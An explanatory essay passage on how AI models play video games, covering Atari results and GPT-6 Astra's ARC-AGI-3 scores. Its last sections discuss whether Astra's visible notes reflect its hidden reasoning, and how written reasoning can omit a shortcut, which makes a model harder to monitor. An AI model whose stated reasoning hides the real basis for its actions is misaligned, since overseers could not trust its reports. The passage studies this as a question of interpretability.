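In Montezuma's Revenge, GPT-4o correctly identified that the explorer should get the key but could not time the moves to reach it, which Sasso and colleagues call a "knowing-doing gap". GPT-4o and the 2015 network both scored zero in the first room. The network had never learned that the key was worth anything, while GPT-4o could identify the goal without practice but lacked the skill that practice would have given it. In Venture, GPT-4o failed even to identify which figure on the screen it controlled.

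Earlier that year, the GitHub user koratkar (2025) had given a simplified first level of the game to Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a computer through its screen. Operator played with only a little help, and koratkar attributed most of its trouble to poor vision.

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 fast games, with each run lasting 30 seconds of game time. To remove several disadvantages, the researchers gave the models the rules of each game, paused the game while the models reasoned, and showed them some of their own recent moves and the results. For 16 of the games, the researchers also had networks trained with PPO on that particular game, and these came first on 14.

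Even with the pauses, the models often misjudged which way an object was moving. In the shooting game Assault, an enemy projectile can appear and hit the player within 0.2 seconds, so misjudging its direction can get the player hit. When the models could see the full record of the game, they sometimes repeated an old sequence of moves regardless of what the new screens showed. They also sometimes followed outdated text in the record that contradicted the current screen.

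AtariBench leaves out Montezuma's Revenge because Fu and colleagues avoided games with sparse feedback, and the models it tested are no longer the strongest. In September 2026, Joey Krug showed OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra playing through level 3 of Montezuma's Revenge, with pauses for reasoning, far beyond GPT-4o's score of zero. But one demonstration does not give an average score, and the model's training data may include walkthroughs of the 1984 game, so it is hard to tell how much its play depended on information from the screen.

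### Astra in games it had never seen

ARC-AGI-3 avoids the problem of walkthroughs by using new games. They are abstract puzzles without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two main scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference is mostly due to what the model could keep from one request to the next. For the lower score, it could keep notes it wrote for itself, which anyone can read. For the higher score, OpenAI's software also preserved the model's internal reasoning, in a form ARC Prize could not see, and compressed long conversations. The two scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but with both at the highest setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

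ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With its hidden reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems, even when those systems could solve the puzzles.

Astra therefore learned these games with less practice than people. That doesn't make it a more efficient learner overall, because the count excludes both what the model learned in training and the players' years of experience. The puzzles are also deterministic, with fixed rules and goals. But learning a new game of this kind no longer requires enormous amounts of practice.

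Astra's notes resemble the symbolic plans researchers used to write by hand. In one puzzle with adjustable coloured mechanisms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a three-step plan in which 8 and 10 stand for colours. Another note listed the screen coordinates of each control, and one from a different game recorded the turn, the player's position and the direction the player faced. Nobody had given Astra this notation, whereas people had supplied EMPA with both its objects and its language. Garnelo and colleagues had wanted a network to learn its symbols from pixels.

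In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, added others for fights and moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who has long argued for symbolic world models, took these results as a vindication. He also said the key unknown is how robust the ability is, and regretted that outsiders know so little about how the system works.

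### Whether the notes explain the moves

A reader can check Astra's notes against the game, for example by looking for a control at the position given in a note. It is harder to establish whether the note explains why Astra made a move.

Notes are most likely to explain a move when they are the only record the model keeps of its own thinking, as in the 62.7% run. An earlier conclusion can then affect a later move only if it is in the notes or the model works it out again. But a large opaque network still reads the notes and chooses the move, and it can misread or ignore them.

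The run that took fewer actions than people used the hidden reasoning as well as its notes, so someone reading only the notes might miss the reason for a move. At the highest reasoning setting, preserving that reasoning and compressing long conversations raised the score by 36 points. ARC Prize did not test the two changes separately, but together they evidently provided something useful that the notes alone did not. Marcus also thought Astra seemed harder to monitor than earlier systems.

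A more direct test would be to change a note and see whether Astra's actions change, as Bush and colleagues did with the plan inside their Sokoban network. If someone changed "retract10 to2" to "retract10 to3" and Astra moved the mechanism to 3, the note would be part of the cause. If Astra still moved it to 2, the real plan would be somewhere else. ARC Prize reported no such test.

Written reasoning can also leave out a shortcut the agent uses to choose its moves. In Pong, an agent could write "follow the ball" while steering by the opponent's paddle, and only a test such as hiding that paddle would reveal the shortcut.

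The programs Astra wrote for the maze are easier to trust as explanations. If Astra runs a route-finding program and plays the moves it outputs, the program determines those moves, and a reader can follow it line by line. Astra's decisions to write that program and to keep using it when the patrols do something unexpected are still opaque.
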